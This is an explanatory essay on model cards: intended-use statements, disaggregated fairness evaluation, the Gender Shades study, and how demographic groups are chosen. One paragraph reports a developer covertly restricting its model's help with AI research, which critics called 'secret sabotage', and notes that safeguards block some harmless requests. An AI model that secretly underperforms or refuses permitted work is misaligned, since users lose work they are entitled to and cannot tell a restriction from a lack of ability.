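# Model cards: disclosing intended use, reporting evaluations, and choosing groups for fairness results

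## What a model card is and why it reports results by group

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a machine-learning model, a program that has learned its task from examples. In it, the developer explains what the model is for, who should use it, how the developer tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. The results by group are the unusual part of the card and the hardest to get right, because someone has to choose the groups and there is no neutral rule for doing so. A model that looks fair on one set of groups can look unfair on another.

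### The proposal of 2019

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. By then, companies were selling models for policing, medicine and hiring with almost no information about how well they worked or for whom, and faults tended to surface only after release, when the people affected complained. Other industries had dealt with similar problems. Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets. Car-safety testers introduced dummies with typically female proportions after researchers found that women suffered more serious head injuries than men in side impacts. Since 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

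Mitchell and colleagues wanted one to two pages per model, in nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, the licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses for which the model is unfit.
3. Factors: anything across which performance may vary, such as groups of people, the camera or microphone, or the lighting.
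4. Metrics: the measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and any cut-off score at which the model's output turns into a yes or a no.
5. Evaluation data: the datasets on which the developer tested the model, and why those.
6. Training data: the same for the data the model learned from or, where that is secret, at least the mix of groups in it.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, for each factor alone and then for factors in combination.
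8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and the people they would fall on, and what the developer did about them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: whatever remains, for instance a group that was missing from the test data.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" presents its list of sections as a starting point that developers can adapt, and includes two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a classifier of toxic comments.

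Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for engineers choosing between models, companies deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and the people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Two pages may not serve all of these readers. An engineer wants cut-off scores and margins of error, while someone whom a model has turned down for a job mostly wants to know whether it makes more mistakes about people like them. Mitchell and colleagues left how different readers understand a card to later research.

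"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that because the developer writes the card, its value "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". The paper says that cards are unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised tightly enough to prevent them from misleading readers, whether deliberately or not. It therefore recommends other checks, such as audits by outsiders and testing by people who try to make the model fail.

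Datasheets and system cards are easy to confuse with model cards. A datasheet, proposed around the same time as the model card, describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. A model card describes the trained model, and Mitchell and colleagues meant the two documents to be provided together. System cards came later and cover a whole deployed product, including its safeguards and safety tests. The companies behind today's large AI systems publish them, and they can run to well over a hundred pages.

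### Why one overall figure is not enough

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of why results should be broken down by group. Suppose a test set holds 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every group A example right and every group B example wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%. The overall figure weights each group by its size in the test set, so the smaller a group is, the more a good average can hide poor results for it. A disaggregated evaluation reports results for each group separately.

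Comparing results by group has often revealed faults. The examples collected by Barocas and colleagues include five commercial speech-recognition systems that got far more words wrong for Black speakers than for white speakers, and six object-recognition systems that did substantially worse on photographs of household goods from poorer countries and homes.

Another drawback of accuracy is that it lumps together different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a screening model flags people who may have a disease, and we test it on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

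| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model catches (80 out of 100, or 80%). The remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags (90 out of 900, or 10%). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are healthy (90 out of 170, or 53%). It is higher than the false positive rate because the same 90 mistakes are divided by the 170 people flagged instead of the 900 healthy people. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who have the condition (20 out of 830, or about 2%).

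This matters when comparing groups. If 500 people in a second group of 1,000 have the disease, and the model still has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, it flags 400 sick people and 50 healthy ones. The false discovery rate drops to 11%. A developer who reports true and false positive rates can truthfully say that the two groups fare alike, while a critic who reports false discovery rates can truthfully say that a flag is wrong about five times as often in the first group. The whole difference comes from how common the disease is in each group.

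Researchers have proposed competing definitions of fairness that differ in which of these rates must be equal across groups. "Equality of opportunity", for example, requires equal false negative rates, and "equality of odds" requires equal false positive rates as well. Mitchell and colleagues did not favor one definition. They pointed out that people who run a surveillance system may care most about the faces it misses, while the people under surveillance care about false alarms, and they advised developers to list all the error rates and explain which ones they had prioritized.

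### Why the proposal asks for combined groups

Mitchell and colleagues asked that model cards report results for single groups, such as women or Black people, and for combinations, such as age and gender together. They took the reason for including combinations from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) had argued that American courts considered discrimination by race or by sex separately, and so overlooked people affected by both. She called this problem intersectionality.

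Her first example is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, decided in 1976. The model card paper describes it as a hiring case, in which the company hired white women as secretaries and Black men as factory workers, leaving Black women no chance of a job. The case in Crenshaw's article is about a layoff. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession, when the company laid off workers by seniority. Five of them sued. They argued that the seniority rule, though neutral on its face, continued the effects of the earlier exclusion, because they were the newest workers only as a result of the company's past refusal to hire Black women.

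The court would not hear the claim in that form. It was willing to look for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". On sex, it observed that General Motors had employed women well before 1964. Those women were white, but that was enough for the court to conclude that there was no past sex discrimination for the seniority rule to perpetuate. It dismissed the race claim too, and suggested that the women join another race case against the company, which missed the point of their suit. The judge also worried about where such claims would end, with new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". (An appeals court let the ruling on the layoffs stand in 1977, for a different reason: the Supreme Court had just held that a genuine seniority system is lawful even if it prolongs discrimination from before the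 Civil Rights Act.)

Even retold as a hiring story, the case shows that a company can pass a check on women and a check on Black people but fail one on Black women. The judge's worry still deserves more credit than it usually gets, because combinations of attributes multiply quickly and anyone who evaluates a model by combined groups has to limit how many they include.

Crenshaw's second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, shows another difficulty that evaluators will recognise. Evidence about a narrower group fits the complaint more closely, but there is less of it. Moore claimed that her employer passed over women and Black workers for promotion. Because she had complained as a Black woman, the court refused to let her represent all women, and she had to prove her case with the few statistics available on Black women alone. The court calculated that promoting just two Black women to supervisor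 would have brought their numbers up to what one would expect by chance, so it would not infer discrimination.

Crenshaw's thesis goes beyond the point that averages can hide differences between groups. She held that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". That claim is about people's lives and legal doctrine. It does not show that a computer program's errors must compound in the same way, which has to be measured. Crenshaw also warned that one cannot repair the exclusion of Black women simply by fitting them into an analysis designed without them. Much the same objection applies to adding a row to a table of results, but the row is still worth including because nobody would have found the results described next without it.

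### Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers in April and May 2017, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. A gender classifier takes a photograph of a face and labels it male or female. Timnit Gebru also co-wrote the model card paper.

The two existing sets of test photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru examined were 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, and in one of them darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people. So they built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures whose pictures anyone may use, and these six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament. Three annotators labelled each face for gender, based on name, title and appearance, and for skin type on the six-step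 Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. A dermatologist then gave the definitive skin labels. Buolamwini and Gebru called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker", and combining these with gender gave four groups of reasonable size. The smallest, darker-skinned women, made up 21.3% of the set, or about 270 people.

| Share of faces given the wrong gender (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
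|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the Face++ column, the error rates by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker skin and 4.7% for lighter, conceal a large difference between darker-skinned men and women. The program did better on darker-skinned men than on any other of the four combined groups, and nearly all its mistakes on darker-skinned faces were mistakes about women. The combined effect of skin type and gender was also larger than the sum of their separate effects. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Being a woman added 5.2 points among lighter-skinned people,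 and darker skin added nothing among men, so if the two effects were separate, darker-skinned women would have an error rate of about 6%. The actual rate was 34.5%. The same calculation gives roughly 8% for Microsoft and 19% for IBM, again far below what Buolamwini and Gebru found. For these three products, at least, something very like Crenshaw's thesis held for error rates.

Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, because those pictures were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held. Microsoft's program made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women, for whom it was wrong 23.8% of the time. Buolamwini and Gebru were cautious about the cause, because skin colour may go together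 with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the data the programs learned from.

It is safer to check what an error rate in a model card divides by than to trust its name. In their paper, Buolamwini and Gebru label their error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the false discovery rate, but their figures are the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong. This is clear from the South African results, where a woman classified as male counts as an error under women, whereas a false discovery rate would count it under men.

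### What happened afterwards

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, before publication, and all three released new versions within about seven months. When the test was repeated in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error had also fallen, so the companies had narrowed the gaps without losing accuracy. Two firms outside the original study, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Being named in public seems to have helped, though nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the year before. The three named companies may also have partly tuned their products to this kind of portrait.

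IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside testers found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its program was more than 99% confident. A model card should disclose this sort of choice, which shows why Mitchell and colleagues did not want readers to depend on the developer's word alone. Barocas and colleagues note that most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations have come from outsiders. Outsiders are more credible, but they usually see only a system's outputs, while developers know how it works inside and seldom publish what they find.

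In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition business, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to American police. Amazon's pause was initially for one year. Barocas and colleagues count such decisions among the effects of Gender Shades. The companies announced them during nationwide protests over racial justice, so it is hard to know how much the study influenced them.

The 2017 error rates are too old to describe current products, but unequal errors have persisted in a related and more consequential task, matching a face to an identity. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African-American women often had the highest false-match rates.

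British police were using a system with the same fault in 2025. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that the Home Office admitted the problem "on some settings" after the National Physical Laboratory tested the tool police use to search their national database. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, the share of searches that return a match for someone who is not in the database. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes the laboratory's figures for a lower setting, where the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was particularly high for Black women. The data-protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial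 recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office replied that it had already bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. The strength of that evidence depends on how many faces from each group the testers used, because a test on a small sample can fail to detect even a large gap.

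NIST still tests one-to-one matching, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the ranking of the best algorithms had changed again by September 2026, but that the differences between demographic groups remained.

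## Stating intended uses, intended users and excluded uses

Nobody can judge a model's error rate without knowing what the model is for. A face matcher with the same error rate might be used to sort holiday photos, where a wrong match is a nuisance, or to search a police database, where a wrong match can get someone arrested. A developer therefore does well to write the intended-use section before running any tests. Mitchell and colleagues divide that section into three prompts: primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses.

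### The three prompts

Under primary intended uses, the developer describes the model's task and how general it is. For example, the developer of a model that names plants from photographs would state whether it should recognise plants worldwide or only those of the Pacific Northwest. The description should be specific enough for readers to judge whether the developer had their own task in mind. "Identifies plants from images" is too vague for that. From "Names 400 wild flowering plants of the Pacific Northwest from a daylight photograph of the flower, and lists the three likeliest species", a gardener in Kent can see that the model isn't intended for plants there. This wording also describes the model's input and output, which *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) adds to its fuller version of the prompt.

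Published cards differ just as widely. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, examined 132 model documents and found most of them vague about the inputs a model can handle. One developer had described a model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", BERT being a common type of language model. Readers could not tell whether it suited news, reviews or social media, or written or spoken Dutch. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, is much more specific. It gives the expected image size and warns that the model may perform poorly when a target is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden or poorly lit. Readers can check these limits against their own camera setup before downloading the model.

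Under primary intended users, the developer describes the people who will operate the model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest distinguishing between groups such as hobbyists and businesses, because this helps indicate how well the model handles varied inputs. Readers have to decide whether they have the knowledge and equipment the developer assumed. "Researchers, developers and enthusiasts" doesn't help them decide. "Walkers and school classes with no botanical training, using a phone; anyone recording sightings for a scientific survey should have a botanist confirm them" is more useful, because it shows which users the developer expects to catch the model's mistakes and which users cannot.

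Warning labels on food and toys inspired the section of a model card on out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list technology that people might confuse with the model and related settings where people might try to use it, and to recommend a better model where there is one. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Another says that a classifier is only for black-and-white images and directs readers to the same group's classifier for colour images.

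Excluded uses should help readers decide whether to avoid using the model for their purpose. "Not for harmful or unlawful purposes" doesn't help a reader who is honestly unsure. A usable exclusion for the plant model would be "Not for deciding whether a plant is safe to eat, because the test photographs include almost no poisonous look-alikes". People would try this, and the reason lets them judge uses that the developer did not list, such as checking a field for poisonous plants before putting horses in it.

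It helps to keep exclusions of this kind apart from warnings about misuse. A forager who trusts the plant model is making a mistake that a card can prevent. Someone who uses an image generator to fake a compromising photograph knows what they are doing, and a card will not stop them. The card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, which *Learning From the Best* (2026) singles out as an example, covers misuse and out-of-scope use in separate sections. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions of "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".)

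### How the stated use shapes the rest of the card

Mitchell and colleagues say the choice of groups, measures and test data should depend on the model's intended use. They give the example of a model for a workplace where the staff are much alike. Suppose it opens the door to employees whose faces it recognises. The groups should then cover everyone who comes to the door, including cleaners and visitors. A false negative locks an employee out and a false positive lets a stranger in, so the employer has to decide which is worse. If the same model sorted photographs of the office party, neither mistake would matter much.

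Mitchell and colleagues recommend two test sets for such a workplace, one that matches the staff and one containing people who are likely to be harder for the model, such as children, the elderly and people from outside the usual workforce. The second set deliberately goes beyond the stated use because routine testing may not reveal a serious fault.

The prompt about users, however, covers only the person who operates the model, and its errors often fall on other people, such as the applicants an employer screens with a hiring model. Mitchell and colleagues list affected people among the readers of a card, and their surveillance example depends on the different interests of the watchers and the watched. Yet none of their three prompts covers the people affected. The closest question, about who might be harmed, comes under ethical considerations near the end of the card, after the developer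 has chosen the groups and run the tests. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) suggest that this late and vaguely defined place may be one reason developers write so little about ethics.

The second sample card in the 2019 paper describes a model from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores online comments for toxicity. The stated uses are helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments. A harmless comment held back by mistake takes a moderator a few seconds to deal with, but its author may be shut out of the conversation. Some users had noticed that the first version of the model did badly on comments containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". A developer who thinks only of moderators has little reason to test for this problem. The card reports a test for it that used made-up sentences into which the testers inserted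 the names of frequently attacked groups.

The toxicity card also protects commenters by excluding two uses of Jigsaw's model, fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. Under the first exclusion, a person decides whether to delete a comment after the model scores it.

A developer can close the gap by adding a line under intended use that identifies the people the model will be used on and whether they have any say in it. For a hiring model, the line might read "Applicants for warehouse jobs in Germany, who cannot opt out and do not see their score". This prompts readers to ask which applicants the model wrongly rejects and whether the test data include anyone like them.

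### The smile detector of 2019

The other sample card covers a model that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Mitchell and colleagues list three kinds of use: fun applications such as putting cartoon smiles on pictures, describing images to blind people, and finding the smiling photographs in a collection. They add that the model is "particularly intended for younger audiences". They rule out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs went by physical appearance and could not know what anyone felt. This exclusion is a good example to follow because a smile detector is easy to mistake for an emotion detector, and the reason given would also rule out using the model to measure how satisfied a shop's customers are.

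The tests used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, which Mitchell and colleagues chose "as a basic proof-of-concept". Annotators had labelled each face as male or female and as young or old, based on appearance. The card gives results for these groups and their combinations, and all four error rates lie between 4% and 14%. The false discovery rate, here the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, is much higher for older men than for the other groups. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate, meaning the model misses more of their smiles.

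| Stated use | What the results show | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon smiles and other fun | Errors are rare enough for a joke | Children and teenagers as a separate group |
| Finding smiling photographs | The model overlooks more smiling men than women | Ordinary snapshots, different cameras, poor light |
| Describing pictures to blind people | "Smiling" is wrong most often for older men | Photographs that blind people take themselves, and whether users can spot an error |

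The results best support using the model to find smiling photographs. Mitchell and colleagues similarly think it is most useful where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an application that looks for "fun moments". The owner of the album can see the pictures and throw out the bad ones. Men may appear in the selection less often than they should, which is a small flaw.

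The evidence is weakest for blind users, who rely on the model's output because they cannot check it. The measure that matters to them is the false discovery rate, the share of "he is smiling" results that are false, and it is highest for older men. Sight loss becomes more common with age, so many of these users will have older husbands, brothers and friends, and will themselves fall outside the "younger audiences" the card names. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to apply the model to a diverse audience. They put this warning in their discussion of the results, but it belongs beside the list of uses.

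The claim about younger audiences is also less well supported than it looks, because the category "young" has no stated age limit and the people in it are celebrities. A low error rate for young actors would be weak evidence about twelve-year-olds. The dataset had no labels for race or skin type either, although the card lists both as factors that could matter and mentions the errors that other researchers had found in similar programs.

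The false discovery rate for older men needs careful interpretation, however. If older men in CelebA smile less often than other people, that alone would raise their rate, as rarer disease did in the screening example. Readers can check by comparing false positive rates, which the card also reports by group and which do not depend on how many people smile. None of the false discovery rates will carry over unchanged to a family album, because people there may smile more or less often than celebrities do.

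### Three ways to get the scope wrong

Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they like, even as simply "labelling images" if that is what the model was built for. This is fair as long as the testing is equally broad, which it rarely is. A statement of intended use helps people decide whether to use a model only if it rules something out. The easiest check is to think of a few things a sensible person might try with the model and see whether the statement excludes any of them.

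Developers have a commercial reason to write this way. Google's *Explore a model card*, which explains the company's cards to readers, says the entry on intended usage is valuable because it helps developers see what the model is designed for and "the benefits of using this model relative to others". Puhlfürß and colleagues looked closely at ten cards and found that nearly all stated intended uses, while fewer covered limitations or inappropriate uses. They suspect that some developers regard cards merely as marketing. Among the exceptions, the card for Whisper, a speech-recognition model, mentions autonomous decision-making as an inappropriate use, and the card for the image generator FLUX.1 mentions fact-checking.

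A developer can also write a scope so narrow that it only shifts the blame. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting whole AI systems, describes the purpose of a scope statement as excluding known issues that the producer "has no intent or ability to resolve". This is reasonable if the developer explains what the issues are. The statement becomes a disclaimer when it gives no reason for an exclusion, or when it excludes the use customers buy the product for. For example, "for research purposes only" is hard to take seriously on a model sold to businesses.

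Warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" have a similar weakness. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, object that such sentences describe neither the tests behind them nor the conditions in which the model fails. Readers therefore can't disprove these warnings or plan around them, whereas a buyer can quickly test PeopleNet's 10-by-10-pixel limit.

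Finally, a statement that was accurate when the developer wrote it may now be out of date. Bhat and colleagues point out that people sometimes reuse models in applications they weren't designed for, and that developers keep changing models after documenting them. The toxicity classifier had reached its fifth version by the time of the 2019 paper, and results for the first would have misled anyone using the fifth. Customer stories are a good place to look for this problem. The card needs revising if the developer promotes a use on its website that the card excludes or never mentions, or if the version number on the card differs from that of the model on offer.

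A dated list of changes makes such gaps easier to spot. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the card's publication on September 3, an appendix on two more models added on September 22, and another added a week later on "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI built on GPT-6 Astra "to handle everything".

### Models for almost everything

The 2019 prompts suit a model with one use. A large language model can draft a contract or help a child with homework, and its developer cannot foresee most of what people will use it for. Three cards dated September 1 to 3, 2026, show how leading companies deal with this.

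Google's model cards still have a heading for intended use. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the section is called "Benefit and Intended Usage" and begins by describing the model as "well-suited for users, developers, and enterprises", which seems to cover almost everyone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, from July, is somewhat more specific and lists "agentic workflows, coding tasks, and multi-week enterprise processes" (in agentic work, the model takes actions by itself). For acceptable uses, it refers the reader to the card for a third model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

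Anthropic defines scope mostly by who may have access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional blocks on risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. The card refers to Anthropic's Usage Policy for prohibited uses and for the conditions on high-risk ones. So do Anthropic's (2026) short summaries of other models on its Transparency Hub, where the entry under "Acceptable Uses" is "See our Usage Policy". The description at the top of a summary can be more informative. The one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists the model's strengths as clearly defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and making documents, slides and spreadsheets.

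The first four sections of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra cover safety, training and internal deployment, but none states an intended use. They do explain that OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes to be under 18, and they give separate test results for this group in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, because OpenAI identifies a group of users and the risks specific to them, and reports how the model performs on those risks.

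A tester can't infer from a broad intended use which groups to compare, which errors are most serious or which test set to use, so the developer ends up choosing these on other grounds. All three companies could fairly reply that "almost anything" is an accurate description of their models' intended use. Even so, a statement would be more useful if it listed the tasks, languages and kinds of user that the developer actually tested, and then the failures it found. Anthropic's sentence "Output quality varies by language" is a start, and would be better if it named the languages in which quality is poor.

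### Usage policies and narrower cards

There is a good case for developers of general-purpose models to rely on usage policies instead of stating intended uses. A company can maintain one policy for all its models, and customers can agree to it in a contract, which they never do with a card. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also enforce the policy. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.1 do this automatically, though the company acknowledges that they will also block some harmless requests.

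That admission belongs in the card because the limit affects what a biologist with a legitimate question can use the model for. Anthropic had recently dropped a policy of covertly restricting the model's use for AI research, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). When a limit is hidden, a researcher who gets poor results cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or has been restricted.

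Acceptable use policies are much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that only 21.2% of their cards mentioned such a policy. Alibaba has one for its popular Qwen models, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms behind a link that people may not have noticed. Most of the 500 models also have permissive open-source licences, which allow use for any purpose and so weaken a policy that forbids some uses. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer usually cannot see what they do with it. Chae and colleagues want developers to use the card to provide information, a standard policy to set the rules, and the licence to make those rules binding.

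Even a perfectly enforced policy leaves out how well the model performs the uses it permits, which readers need to know. A policy might allow a charity to summarise asylum interviews in Tigrinya without stating how often the summaries are wrong. This seems to me the decisive objection to replacing the statement of use entirely with a policy.

Narrower cards avoid this problem by describing one application at a time. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards" for applications built by giving instructions to a general model. Its example is a chat program that describes football players. The program is mainly for education, and professional scouting and questions unrelated to the data are out of scope. Excluding scouting makes sense because the data cover men who played in the Premier League in 2017–18, and clubs need more recent data to recruit players. With a scope this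 specific, a tester knows which questions to ask and which players to ask about.

The drawback is that people who build applications on someone else's model know little about how it was made, and the model may change every few months. *What You Prompt is What You Get* therefore recommends that builders record the exact version they used. Large companies can write narrow cards for their own models, but the information in those cards may not be equally specific. Google DeepMind's (2026) card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which helps robots understand their surroundings, describes the model's use quite specifically, but readers have to consult the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, for the robotics model's known limitations. An engineer who wants to know when a robot might misjudge a distance needs limitations measured on robots.

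The two kinds of card work best together because their writers know different things. A recruitment firm that uses a general model to rank applicants knows who the applicants are and can test the rankings on real applications, while the model's developer knows which languages it tested and where the model tends to fail. But many people put such questions straight to a chatbot. When a café owner pastes in six CVs and asks which candidate to interview, no firm has written a card for that use, so any warning in a card would have to come from the general model's developer.

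## Choosing the attributes and categories people are sorted into

A tester can learn from a good statement of intended use whom a model will affect, but still has to sort those people into groups. If a results table has a row for Asian women over 60, someone made four decisions to produce it. They chose the attributes, which were race, gender and age, but not disability or accent. They chose the categories within each attribute, which put Pakistani and Korean women in the same row. They split age, which is continuous, at 60. They also decided whether the women themselves, an annotator looking at photographs, or a program would assign the labels. Each decision has several defensible options, and the choice can change the result.

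### Which attributes

Mitchell and colleagues let developers choose which attributes a model card covers, but ask them to consider the model's intended use and which groups are most vulnerable to unjust treatment where it will be used. For programs that analyse faces, Barocas and colleagues list race, gender, age, skin tone, facial hair, hairstyle, glasses, expression and pose, all of which researchers have found to affect performance. Most evaluators pick one or two attributes, usually those that identify disadvantaged groups, because a model's errors can compound the injustices those groups already face.

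An engineer looking for the cause of the errors might choose differently. Suppose a face-recognition system fails on 10% of people with long hair and 2% of people with short hair, whatever their gender. If 80% of the women and 10% of the men in the test have long hair, the system fails on 8.4% of women and 2.8% of men. Reporting by gender shows that the system fails three times as often on women, while comparing men and women with the same length of hair shows no gap. Both results are correct, but a card with only the second would hide women's higher failure rate. Barocas and colleagues discuss a similar case and consider it reasonable to attribute the gap to gender, since the link between hairstyle and gender is no coincidence. They add that ignoring hairstyle makes the cause harder to find.

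Other gaps may come from how the data was collected. When NIST tested face recognition programs in 2019, they failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than photographs of Black or white people. According to NIST's report, this may have been because the time between the two photographs in each pair varied.

No developer can test everything that matters, so Mitchell and colleagues ask for two lists of factors. "Relevant factors" are those the developer can foresee affecting performance, and "evaluation factors" are those for which the card gives results. The developer has to explain how they identified the relevant factors and, if the lists differ, why. The smile detector's card lists eight relevant factors: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. It gives results only for gender and age, because no public collection of smiling faces had labels for the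 rest.

This makes it harder to omit a known weakness. A developer can still leave an inconvenient attribute off both lists, which is a good reason to require the explanation of how the relevant factors were identified. The sample card for the toxicity classifier has only one list, which contains terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race, so readers can't tell whether Jigsaw considered disability and left it out or never thought of it. A lack of labelled data is a better excuse for not testing an attribute when a model is new than when a company has been selling it for three years. Buolamwini and Gebru also lacked suitable labelled data, so they built their own test set.

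For the German warehouse-hiring model, an entry that a works council could use might read: "The relevant attributes are sex, age, disability, and whether German is the applicant's first language. We identified these from past complaints and interviews with recruiters. We evaluated the model by sex and age, which applicants state on the form. We did not ask about disability because applicants told us they feared the answer would count against them."

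### Race and gender, or skin tone and hairstyle

An evaluator can group people by social categories, such as race and gender, or by properties that are more or less visible in a photograph, such as skin tone, hairstyle and glasses. Barocas and colleagues stress that people created the social categories, that these categories vary between countries and periods, and that societies use them to treat people differently.

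The case for grouping people by race and gender is that these attributes shape people's lives and define many of the most disadvantaged groups. Evaluators also need some information about race to find out whether a model adds to racial inequality. But it is hard to decide which group each person belongs to. An identity card may show a gender that its holder rejects, and often nobody has asked the people in the test set how they identify. An evaluator who guesses from appearance implies that all members of a group look a certain way, or that nobody else does, and many people find this insulting even when the guess is correct.

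Observable properties, such as hair length and skin tone, avoid much of this difficulty as long as the evaluator doesn't use them as a stand-in for race or gender. But Barocas and colleagues ask how short hair has to be to count as "short", and why anyone would care about its length if not for its connection with gender. A result for skin tone also supports only weak conclusions about race, because people of any one race vary widely in skin tone.

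Barocas and colleagues leave the choice open. It depends largely on the model's input. A face matcher processes pixels, so skin tone and lighting are close to the causes of its errors, and an engineer can act on a result for either. A hiring model that processes CVs has no direct data on skin tone. If it disadvantages Black applicants, it does so through names, schools, addresses and gaps in employment, and only a comparison by race will reveal that. For a face matcher that police use, the best card would report results by both skin tone and race, since the engineer needs to know about skin tone and the public will ask about race.

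### Official categories change too

Many developers borrow their categories from a government. That saves argument and makes results comparable, but governments revise their lists.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the race and ethnicity categories for all federal data through Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. It first issued the directive in 1977, largely to help enforce civil rights laws, and revised it in 1997. The directive describes its categories as social and political, not biological. The latest revision (OMB, 2024) raised the number of minimum categories to seven: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African.

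The Middle Eastern or North African category is new. The 1997 standard counted people from that region as White. If a speech-recognition program made many errors with Iranian and Egyptian speakers, a developer who followed that standard would have put those errors in the White row, where the results for a much larger number of other speakers would have hidden them. The boundary of the new category is also debatable. Some commenters wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people, but in a large 2015 test of the question, most people with those identities did not choose it.

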